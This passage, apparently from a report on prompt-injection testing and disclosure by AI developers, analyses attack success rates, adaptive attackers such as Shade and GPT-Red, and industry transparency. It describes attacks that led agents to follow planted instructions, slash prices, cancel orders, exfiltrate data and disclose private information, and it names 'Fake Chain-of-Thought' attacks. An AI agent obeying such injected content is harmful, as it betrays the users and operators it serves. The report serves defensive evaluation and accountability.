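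The July browser test gives more direct evidence of clustering. Without safeguards, about 48 of 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, or 3.70%. If all the environments had been equally hard to attack, those successes would have been spread over about 40 of them, but they occurred in only 11, where more than 40% of attempts succeeded. The 3.70% average therefore overstates the risk for most of the tasks in the test and understates it by a factor of more than ten for a few.

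### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Gray Swan's benchmark is static, meaning every model faces the same prepared attacks. The firm built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. The attacks come from public competitions, and their goals include stealing or destroying data, compromising a system and moving money. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that tended to work on more than one model. The version used for Anthropic's July figures had 1,130 attacks, covering coding, computer use and other tool use.

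A fixed test makes it easier to compare models, but it favours a model that nobody has attacked yet. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its results. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the competitors never had a chance to adapt their attacks to the models that remain. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a "false sense of security", because a model may resist known attacks and still fall for new ones.

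An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the agent does. For coding and computer use, Anthropic relies on Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and advice from human experts. According to Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan trains its coding attacker on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the latest ones. The September browser test also used attacks that testers had first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

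In these tests, attackers did much of their adapting against older models, whereas a criminal with a subscription can practise on the current one. Anthropic argues that its Shade tests favour the attacker in other ways. The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 tries at each, while a real attacker doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. Both points are fair, but they have opposite effects on the published rates, so it is hard to say whether those rates are higher or lower than a determined attacker would achieve.

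A better attacker can change the result. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The new version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on Opus 5 without safeguards, and at least once in every scenario. In July, Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.56% with the earlier attacker. That rate was accurate for the earlier attacker but did not indicate how the model would do against a stronger one.

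Anthropic also tested the new attacker against its "prompt injection probes", the classifiers that scan incoming content. The attack success rate fell to 18.21%, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive and published the result as a stress test rather than a forecast of real attacks. It plans to use this attacker for its main coding benchmark from now on.

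People can also attack the newest model directly. Anthropic reported results from a live bug bounty of this kind in earlier system cards, but in July it was still setting up the one for Opus 5.

### How OpenAI trains and tests GPT-Red

OpenAI trains GPT-Red through self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defender models learn at the same time. Like OpenAI's earlier attacker for the Atlas browser, GPT-Red is rewarded for successful attacks. The defenders are rewarded for resisting attacks and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working, so GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied ones. OpenAI used as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a product. It keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it.

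At the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI set it against, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then tested it on scenarios it had not trained on, in a copy of the arena from a public attack competition. GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These are per-scenario rates, so they depend on how many attempts each side made, and a program can make far more than a person.

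OpenAI also tested GPT-Red more realistically, on an office vending machine operated by an AI agent. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A test on one vending machine can't establish a success rate, but it is good evidence that attacks that work in a simulation can also work on a live product. In another test with 10 scenarios, GPT-Red stole data from a coding agent in more of them than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had simply instructed to attack.

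OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That figure is an average, and a particular type of attack may succeed more often. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which, judging by the name, imitate the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. For Sol, OpenAI says only that their success rate is below 10%.

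Indirect injections worked more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) drew attention to this gap in August, after OpenAI added the results to the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 using a robustness score, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. The score for indirect injections rose by less than four points, from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The score for direct injections reached 99.99%.

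The improvement on Gray Swan's benchmark was much smaller, about threefold. On a set of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance of a success within 15 tries fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Astra's rate is higher than in OpenAI's internal test partly because the attacker gets 15 tries. But by the formula above, 8.5% within 15 tries requires an average of at least 0.6% for a single try, nearly three times the rate in the internal test.

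The measure itself accounts for some of the difference in improvement. When attacks in a scenario succeed very often to begin with, the 15-try figure falls slowly. If the chance of success per try drops from 50% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries drops only from almost 100% to 79%. Training probably also contributes, because OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and used GPT-Red's automated tests for the internal figures, whereas Gray Swan's attacks came from outside competitors. An outside test is therefore better evidence of how a model will handle attacks that its developer did not think of.

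The success rate also depends on the scenario. OpenAI tested its models on a browsing task where they could find a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI discusses this test under communication between agents rather than prompt injection, but the instructions still came from content with no authority over the model. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate doesn't represent ordinary use, just as the 3.77% rate doesn't represent every possible attack.

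### With and without safeguards

The zero for Opus 5 in 129 browser environments applies only with "auto mode" on, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without the probes or the classifier, attacks succeeded in the 11 environments mentioned above. Auto mode had a larger effect on other models. For Opus 4.8, it cut the success rate from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, whose record Gray Swan result Anthropic announced in June, succeeded 29.7% of the time in the browser test without safeguards and never succeeded with auto mode on.

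In the browser, then, most of the protection for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 came from the safeguards around the model. The figure of zero may not apply to a business that builds its own agent on one of these models without equivalent safeguards. Neither figure measures the risk to someone who uses Anthropic's Cowork product with auto mode off. Cowork always runs the probes, so that person's risk presumably lies between the two.

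The probes make less difference in some other settings. In the September computer-use test, two of 2,800 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without the probes, and the success rate was the same with them.

A safeguard against one danger can make another worse. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This is meant to stop people from using the stronger model for hacking, but the older model is easier to manipulate. In the September coding test with the original Shade attacker, Anthropic found that 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8, where attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the overall rate of 9.26% almost entirely reflects the older model. The fallback also accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks in Fable 5.1's browser test without safeguards,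 but it made no noticeable difference on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Anthropic said in September that it was working on how its classifiers interact. The successor model, Claude Fable 5.2, still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but such blocks fell by about 60% in early testing, according to Help Net Security. Fewer requests should therefore reach Opus 4.8, though the same weakness will affect those that do.

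### What a zero can and cannot rule out

Even with safeguards on, zero successes in 129 environments does not mean that the true rate is zero. Treat the environments as independent trials, each with the same chance p of a successful attack. The probability that all 129 attacks fail is (1 − p)^129. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

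(1 − p)^129 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023.

The true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, because at that rate a tester would still see no successes about one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. For the 110 environments in the September browser test, where attacks also failed every time against Opus 5 with auto mode on, the limit is about 2.7%.

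It is safer to base the limit on the number of environments than on the 1,290 trials (10 attempts per environment). Using all the trials would give a limit of about 0.23%, but only if the attempts were independent. The results without safeguards show that successes cluster heavily by environment, so a tenth failed attempt in the same environment adds little information.

Both calculations also assume that the test environments resemble the ones where people will use the agent. Anthropic selected its environments by hand and filled them with attacks from professional red-teamers, which probably makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But no statistical limit covers a type of attack that was not in the test. The coding results with the two versions of Shade show how large that gap can be.

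Very low rates above zero have a similar weakness, because they depend on a handful of successes. On the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark in September, Fable 5.1 had the best result of any Claude model so far, with an attack success rate of 0.1% for one try and 1.0% within 15. Those figures come from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the single-run rate would be about 0.02% to 0.16%. A difference of one or two successes between models at this level is not meaningful, and Anthropic itself treats two and five successes out of 2,800 as indistinguishable.

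### From a rate to a number of incidents

A low attack success rate can still produce many incidents when many people use the same agent. Suppose, for illustration, that one company's agents open 100 million web pages a day and that one page in 100,000 carries an injection, roughly the frequency in the scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite. The agents then encounter 1,000 injections a day. If 0.2% of them work, attackers succeed twice a day, or about 730 times a year. At 2.3%, the upper limit for the result of zero successes in 129 environments, they succeed 23 times a day.

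Injections on ordinary web pages are probably weaker than the ones Gray Swan selected, so 0.2% may be too high for them. At that same rate, a criminal who emails one message to 50,000 people whose agents read their mail would hijack 100 mailboxes on average.

But that expected number can be misleading, because agents that share one model tend to fail together. In an extreme case, one wording in 500 might work every time and the other 499 never. The average success rate would still be 0.2%, but of 500 campaigns that each used a different wording, 499 would fail completely and one would hijack all 50,000 mailboxes. A criminal can also test wordings on a personal account and send only the one that works. The published rate is a poor guide to how often such an attacker will succeed. The time it takes to find a working message, and the time the company takes to notice and block it, may matter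 more.

### When the test changes

Anthropic tested Opus 5 for its July and September system cards. The table shows the results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. On the Gray Swan benchmark, "safeguards off" means the model ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | System card | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
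|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 10 attempts per environment | July | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 environments | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Browser, 10 attempts per environment | September | 2.09% of attempts; 7 of 110 environments | 0%; 0 of 110 |
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario, original attacker | July | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario, original attacker | September | 2.68% of attempts; 27 of 40 scenarios | 0.39%; 11 of 40 |
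| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario, stronger attacker | September | 90.93% of attempts; 40 of 40 scenarios | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 tries | July | 2.0% | – |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 tries | September | 4.8% | – |

The attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark more than doubled between the two cards, but this is not evidence that the model became weaker, because the test changed. The benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and Anthropic began to include the fallback to older models. The fallback probably also explains much of the rise in the coding test with the original attacker, since Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5.

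GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern. Anthropic reported a rate of 20.0% within 15 tries in July, and OpenAI reported 27.0% on the larger set in September. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% from July with Astra's 8.5% from September would therefore exaggerate the difference between them. The September sets also differ slightly, with 1,804 attacks in Anthropic's card and 1,810 in OpenAI's, and OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on.

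Corrections can also make earlier and later figures hard to compare. Gray Swan found that its earlier runs "without thinking" on the newest Claude models had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. For Opus 5 in computer use without thinking and without safeguards, Anthropic published a rate of 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September, although the September test also included fallbacks. Anthropic disclosed the error in the September card, but readers who had only the July figure would have no reason to doubt it.

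Companies also stop using tests when new models all score too well for the results to show which one is safer. Anthropic has retired Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its own injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", for the same reason.

Once a company stops reporting a test, though, outsiders can't see whether a later model does worse on it. The replacement is usually harder, so the published rate jumps even if the agent has improved. Anthropic's browser results were 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and zero for Opus 5 the following July, but they came from different tests, so the drop doesn't by itself show progress.

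A company that changes its test can link the old and new results by running both tests on the same models for at least one release. Anthropic did this in September with the two versions of Shade. Without safeguards, the original attacker had nearly the same success rate against Fable 5 (9.70%) and Fable 5.1 (9.26%). The stronger attacker succeeded in 86.87% of its attempts on Fable 5 and 56.87% on Fable 5.1. Anthropic attributes that gap almost entirely to how often each model handed its requests to Opus 4.8.

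## How much does each company publish?

As of December 2026, Anthropic publishes the most detailed results on prompt injection, and OpenAI has closed much of the gap since the spring. Google had published no attack success rate for its Gemini 3 models by June, yet its Gemini 4 models did best when Gray Swan compared leading models in December. The amount a company publishes is therefore a poor guide to how well its agents resist attack. But when a company publishes little, its customers have to rely on whatever outsiders choose to test.

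### VentureBeat's two comparisons

In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had disclosed about Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Anthropic gave attack success rates for each surface, for up to 200 attempts, with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave benchmark scores, but did not break them down by surface or show how they changed under repeated attack. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet and claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections", but compared it only with its own earlier models. Readers cannot tell how high the risk is from a relative claim like this, since an attack success rate that falls by half may have gone from 2% to 1% or from 80% to 40%.

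VentureBeat also criticized Anthropic for no longer reporting results for direct injections. Anthropic stopped because it considers indirect injections a bigger threat to businesses. VentureBeat found this reasoning sound but said the change makes results harder to compare from year to year.

The second comparison, in June, added Meta and covered newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 was 244 pages long and gave results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. For GPT-5.5, VentureBeat found a single figure from OpenAI, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link an agent to services such as email. Google still gave no number, and its separate report on severe risks did not cover prompt injection.

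Meta tested two of its guardrails rather than a model. It ran a classifier called PromptGuard 2 and an auditing tool called AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 simulated tasks. Together they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. Developers can use this result when adding the guardrails to an agent, but it does not show how any particular Meta product would perform.

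The companies also differed in how they reported declines in performance. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that Opus 4.8 resisted attacks in coding less well than its predecessor. OpenAI's connector score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which means the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI did not describe this as a regression.

VentureBeat warned against comparing the companies' figures because there is no industry standard for measuring prompt injection. In July, Anthropic published results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the same Gray Swan benchmark, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Comparing the companies' June figures would have made GPT-5.5 look far safer instead, since attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against it on connectors and 31.5% of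 the time against Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards.

### What had changed by December

OpenAI's disclosures have changed the most since June. In August it added results for direct and indirect injections to the GPT-5.6 system card. In September, its GPT-6 Astra card added Gray Swan's estimates of the attack success rate within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The table shows what each company had disclosed by the dates given.

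| Company | Surfaces tested | Absolute rates or relative claims | Repeated attempts | Safeguards on and off | Outside testers | Regressions stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May to September 2026 | Browser, coding, computer use, tool use | Absolute | Up to 200 | Both | Gray Swan; live bug bounty for Opus 4.8 | Yes, with figures |
| OpenAI, September to November 2026 | Coding, computer use and tool use, combined | Absolute | Up to 15 | On, in Gray Swan's test of Astra | Gray Swan | Yes, for jailbreaks |
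| Google, Gemini 3, June 2026 | None published | Relative | None published | None published | Four organisations, not specifically for injection | None; improvement claimed |
| Meta, Llama guardrails, June 2026 | Simulated agent tasks | Absolute | None published | Both | None found | Not applicable |
| Perplexity, Comet, February 2026 | None found | None found | None found | None found | Trail of Bits | None found |

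OpenAI's results now show customers how the risk grows with repeated attempts, but they no longer include a separate rate for the connectors customers might use with a mailbox. OpenAI retired its connector test, which had covered the only surface for which VentureBeat found a result in June. The Gray Swan results combine coding, computer use and tool use in one figure.

OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models in November. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and said it had adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, praised OpenAI for reporting this plainly. The regression concerned jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, but OpenAI called it a regression, which it had not done for the connector score in April. Anthropic's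 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The column on outside testers needs the most caution, because a tester's name does not show what the tester examined. VentureBeat's first comparison listed the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside testers of Gemini 3, but for red teaming in general. Gray Swan's work for Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, is specifically about indirect injection. It draws on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models (Dziemian 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Competitors had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, and they succeeded at least sometimes against every model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design the competition.

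Google's row also leaves out the company's account, discussed earlier, of how Chrome restricts an agent. Customers can use that account to judge what a hijacked agent could reach, but not how often attackers are likely to hijack it.

### Evidence from outside testers

Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot are harder to compare in this way. Microsoft's 2025 documents on its Windows agent describe the danger and the limits on what the agent can access, but give no test results. Outsiders have measured how well xAI's and Moonshot's models resist attack, but those results don't show how much either company discloses.

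Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 that gives results for many models on the same tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind. The attackers' success rate was 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

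Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It supplies testing tools to Anthropic and has tested models with OpenAI, so it has ties to the industry. Its result for Nvidia is some evidence of independence, since the two companies had just developed 12 safety benchmarks together.

The networking company Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single-message attacks, then ran 1,456 longer conversations in which the attacker could try again after a refusal. Against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, the success rate rose from 34.1% for single messages to 88.3% for conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. It rose from 18.1% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus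 4.6. Only Amazon's three models were more vulnerable to single messages than to conversations.

Cisco calls these attacks prompt injection, but many of its examples, such as adopting a persona or rewording a refused request, are closer to jailbreaks as defined earlier. The results are therefore weak evidence about hidden instructions in an email. They better support Cisco's criticism of how companies report their tests. Cisco argued that many model cards rely on single-message rates, which rank the models in a different order than rates from longer conversations do. It asked companies to publish both, with separate rates for each type of attack.

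Cisco also proposed that a company should hold back a model for further review if the model's resistance to the most successful types of attack falls by more than three percentage points. OpenAI's connector score fell by 3.5 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Cisco did not design its rule for that test, but under a similar rule, a company would at least have to treat such a drop as a regression.

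### Audits of agents and of models

Journalists mostly compare a few leading companies, but academic researchers have checked a wider range of agents and found that most developers disclose very little about safety. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, covers 30 agents and draws on public information and correspondence with their developers, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Leon Staufer of Cambridge led the project, which included researchers from MIT, Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

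The AI Agent Index's researchers filled in a set of fields for each agent and gave its developer four weeks to correct them. By publication, 23% of the companies had replied, and only four of the 30 agents had received substantive comments, according to the Index's *Further Details*. The researchers also used GPT-5.2 with web search to look for mistakes, and people then checked its suggestions against the sources.

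The *2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 AI agents, with eight safety-related fields for each. Its researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 fields (56%). Only four agents had a formal system card. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no evidence of independent testing for 23, as summarised by Liarokapis (2026) in *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap*.

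Developers of more autonomous agents published safety evaluations somewhat more often, but most still published none. Of the 13 agents that the researchers classed as frontier agents, four had published safety evaluations from their developers. AI Agent Store's *AI Agent News Today* (2026) lists ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use among the four. Google had therefore published an evaluation for at least one agent, although VentureBeat found no injection rate for Gemini 3.

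The lack of information matters most for browser agents, which the researchers placed at the two highest levels of autonomy. Users have few chances to intervene while these agents work, so they depend heavily on the agents' safeguards. In Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), Staufer said that recent agents can do longer tasks without human involvement, but "we don't see more information on the safety of these systems".

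An empty field means the researchers found nothing public, though the company may have run tests that it keeps private. A completed field can describe a weak test. The index covers agents available by December 2025, so it predates OpenAI's additions and most of Anthropic's results described here. Those two companies already published more than most, so their newer disclosures are no reason to think that other developers have caught up.

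The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, rather than about agents. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Developers disclosed least about training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release. The 2025 transparency index added new criteria and companies, so the fall does not show that every developer disclosed less.

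Training data and computing resources have little to do with whether an agent will follow instructions in a stranger's email. A company could therefore score well on this index without telling customers anything about how its browser agent handles hostile pages, or score badly despite publishing detailed injection tests because it won't describe its training data. The AI Agent Index covers more relevant information for someone choosing an agent, though it does not measure how safe the agents are.

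### The same model in a product and through an API

Even a detailed result can mislead a customer who buys the model in a different form from the one tested. Developers sell models inside their own products, such as a browser extension, and through an API, which lets other companies connect their software to the model. VentureBeat reported in June that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with the safeguards in Claude in Chrome and Cowork, and that Anthropic provides the model through the API without those safeguards. It therefore advised businesses to get written confirmation of which success rate applies to them.

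The figure without safeguards is closer to what an API customer buys, but it isn't an exact match either, because Anthropic ran the July browser test in Cowork's harness even without the safeguards. A company that builds its own browser agent will use different instructions and tools, so its rate may be higher or lower.

The distinction can also affect which model a business should choose. With auto mode on, the July browser test showed no difference between Claude Opus 5 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 5, because no attack succeeded against either. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 and 0.93% of attempts on Sonnet 5, so an API customer without equivalent safeguards would have reason to prefer Sonnet 5 for browsing. For computer use without safeguards, Opus 5 was more resistant, with attacks succeeding 0.54% of the time, compared with 2.25% for Sonnet 5.

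Instructions alone can make an agent much less likely to make unauthorised transactions. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy that tells them when to stop and ask the user. It tested models with and without this policy in simulated workplaces, using confusing requests and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. The policy made a much smaller difference for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 6.8% without it and 4.3% with it.

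These tests measured an agent's judgement rather than its resistance to injection, but they illustrate the same gap. A business that buys Sol through the API and writes its own instructions may not get the lower rate, and neither figure shows how a different confirmation policy would perform.

The gap is widest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only the business running the model can add safeguards around it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argued that such a business needs to know how the model behaves by default. A developer's tests of separate guardrails, such as Meta's, apply only if the business installs them.

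### A model's card and the products built on it

A customer can find detailed results for a model but none for the product that uses it. A company usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, and may build new products on that model for months afterwards. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

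A new product can change the risk even when the model stays the same. In the inbox example, suppose the model resists 99% of injections in the tests on its card. In a product where the model can only draft replies, a successful injection produces a bad draft that the user may notice. In a product where it works through incoming mail overnight and sends replies by itself, a successful injection could make it send out the tax return by morning, even though the chance that it obeys a given message could be the same in both products.

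The model's card can cover these differences only if the developer also tests the product. The card would need to describe which accounts the agent can reach, which actions need confirmation and what the agent remembers between tasks. An appendix is a sensible place for this, because readers can find the product's limits next to the model's results. For its browser test, Anthropic instead reported results for the model inside a real product, but those results may not apply to a product with different permissions.

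Some companies build agents on models developed by others. The model's developer may know nothing about the product, and the product's maker may have little influence over the model, so a buyer needs information from both. The AI Agent Index is useful partly because it checks for safety information about each agent instead of relying only on the underlying model's card.

### Does publishing bad results hurt a company?

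Companies that publish high attack success rates give journalists more to put in a headline than companies that publish nothing, which could discourage disclosure. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals on a Gray Swan benchmark, but attackers still succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also included the phrase "still falls to strong attacks alarmingly often". Rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 appeared only in the article's text.

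VentureBeat's June comparison began similarly, with the 31.5% success rate of attacks against Anthropic's browser agent. It later called that figure "the one solid piece of ground" in the comparison, because the other companies had published nothing equivalent. Readers who stopped at the opening could easily have concluded that Anthropic had the least secure product.

There is also evidence that publishing can help a company. In July 2026, the same news site that had called the success rate alarming ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though it explained in the article that the zero rate applied only with auto mode on. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted Anthropic's comparison with its rivals at length. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general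 case, but "we are getting much ...". He would have had much less to judge if Anthropic had claimed only "increased resistance".

Anthropic appears to have seen the result as good publicity. Boris Cherny, who works at the company, called Opus 5 its "least prompt injectable model yet" and was more excited about this than about any of the model's other scores. He also said the result was "a bit buried in the system card", in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), who linked to page 73. Companies have a reason to publicise favourable results from a long document, but unfavourable ones can go unnoticed unless a journalist finds them.

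Withholding results also protects a company less than it once did, because others can test its models and publish what they find. In July, Anthropic reported Gray Swan results for its rivals' models. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic tested the models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. It also warned that its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable, because that model was in the competition that supplied the attacks. A company that considers such a test unfair has a good reason to publish its own figures.

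Most of this evidence comes from companies with good results. Anthropic had the best scores in several of these comparisons, so we can't tell from its experience whether a company with poor scores would also benefit from publishing them. Timing can make bad results easier to disclose. OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the larger Gray Swan benchmark when it launched GPT-6 Astra, which did much better, so the older model's weakness helped to advertise the new one. Customers who had used Sol since the summer would have benefited from seeing the figure earlier.

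Companies sometimes publish bad results for a model they are still promoting. In September, Anthropic disclosed how often Gray Swan's stronger attacker had beaten Opus 5, less than six weeks after presenting the model as its most robust yet. Such a disclosure is better evidence of candour than a record-low attack success rate, because Anthropic could more easily have kept reporting the older attacker's results.

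Shared tests make publishing less damaging for a company, because its rate appears alongside its rivals' rates instead of alone in a headline. Kolter hopes that Gray Swan's tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. The tracker also gives companies that have published little a reason to say more when they do well. Google has the best injection results on the tracker, but to cite them it must use the kind of absolute rate that it left out of its Gemini 3 documents.

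## Which norms of security disclosure do the companies draw on, and do they fit?

The companies mostly follow the practice of ordinary software security, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and the maker fixes it before anyone publishes the details. OpenAI kept to this order in December 2025, when it strengthened its browser agent before describing the resignation-letter attack, and EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot has a CVE number like any other software flaw. The practice suits faults in the software around a model but is a poor fit for the model's own tendency to follow a stranger's instructions, because no developer can yet eliminate that tendency with a patch.

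### How software makers handle a flaw

The usual process is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), it begins when someone finds a vulnerability and must decide what to do and whom to tell, and it ends when no further action is needed and no one else needs to be told. The centre, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since 1988. Two international standards cover the maker's side. ISO/IEC 29147, which ISO (2018) last confirmed in 2024, covers disclosing vulnerabilities. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the technical work between receiving a report and disclosing the vulnerability, according to a summary of CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 29147:2020* (2020).

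Suppose a researcher discovers that a webmail service shows other people's attachments to anyone who changes one number in a web address. The researcher sends the maker a private report with a short demonstration. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, recommends that the maker acknowledge the report within a set time, such as two or three business days. The maker then triages the report by checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. Once its engineers have a fix, they look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product and let the researcher test the fix. The maker then publishes an advisory that anyone can read without logging in.

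Researchers and makers also agree on how long to keep the details private. Ninety days is a common limit, after which many researchers publish whether or not a fix exists. CISA advises makers against blanket non-disclosure agreements and against silent fixes, in which a maker repairs a flaw without mentioning it. Customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know what it repairs.

The advisory normally includes a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the maker of a product usually gets the first chance to assign one. The CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, along with the type or cause of the weakness, and it should list the versions that contain the fix. Many makers add a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which they calculate from set questions,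 such as whether the attacker can work over a network and how difficult the attack is. The CVE number itself only identifies the flaw. As Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable said at a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, a record establishes that a flaw exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first.

### Full disclosure and open design

Researchers and makers argued for years before they settled on coordinated disclosure. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish every detail of a flaw immediately, including a working attack. They argued that makers ignored private reports, that criminals might already know of the flaw, and that users had a right to protect themselves. Makers replied that immediate publication gave criminals the attack before users could install a fix. Coordinated disclosure gave the maker some time to fix the flaw and the researcher a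 date for publishing it. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the safety non-profit FAR.AI, call it a "hard-won compromise" in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

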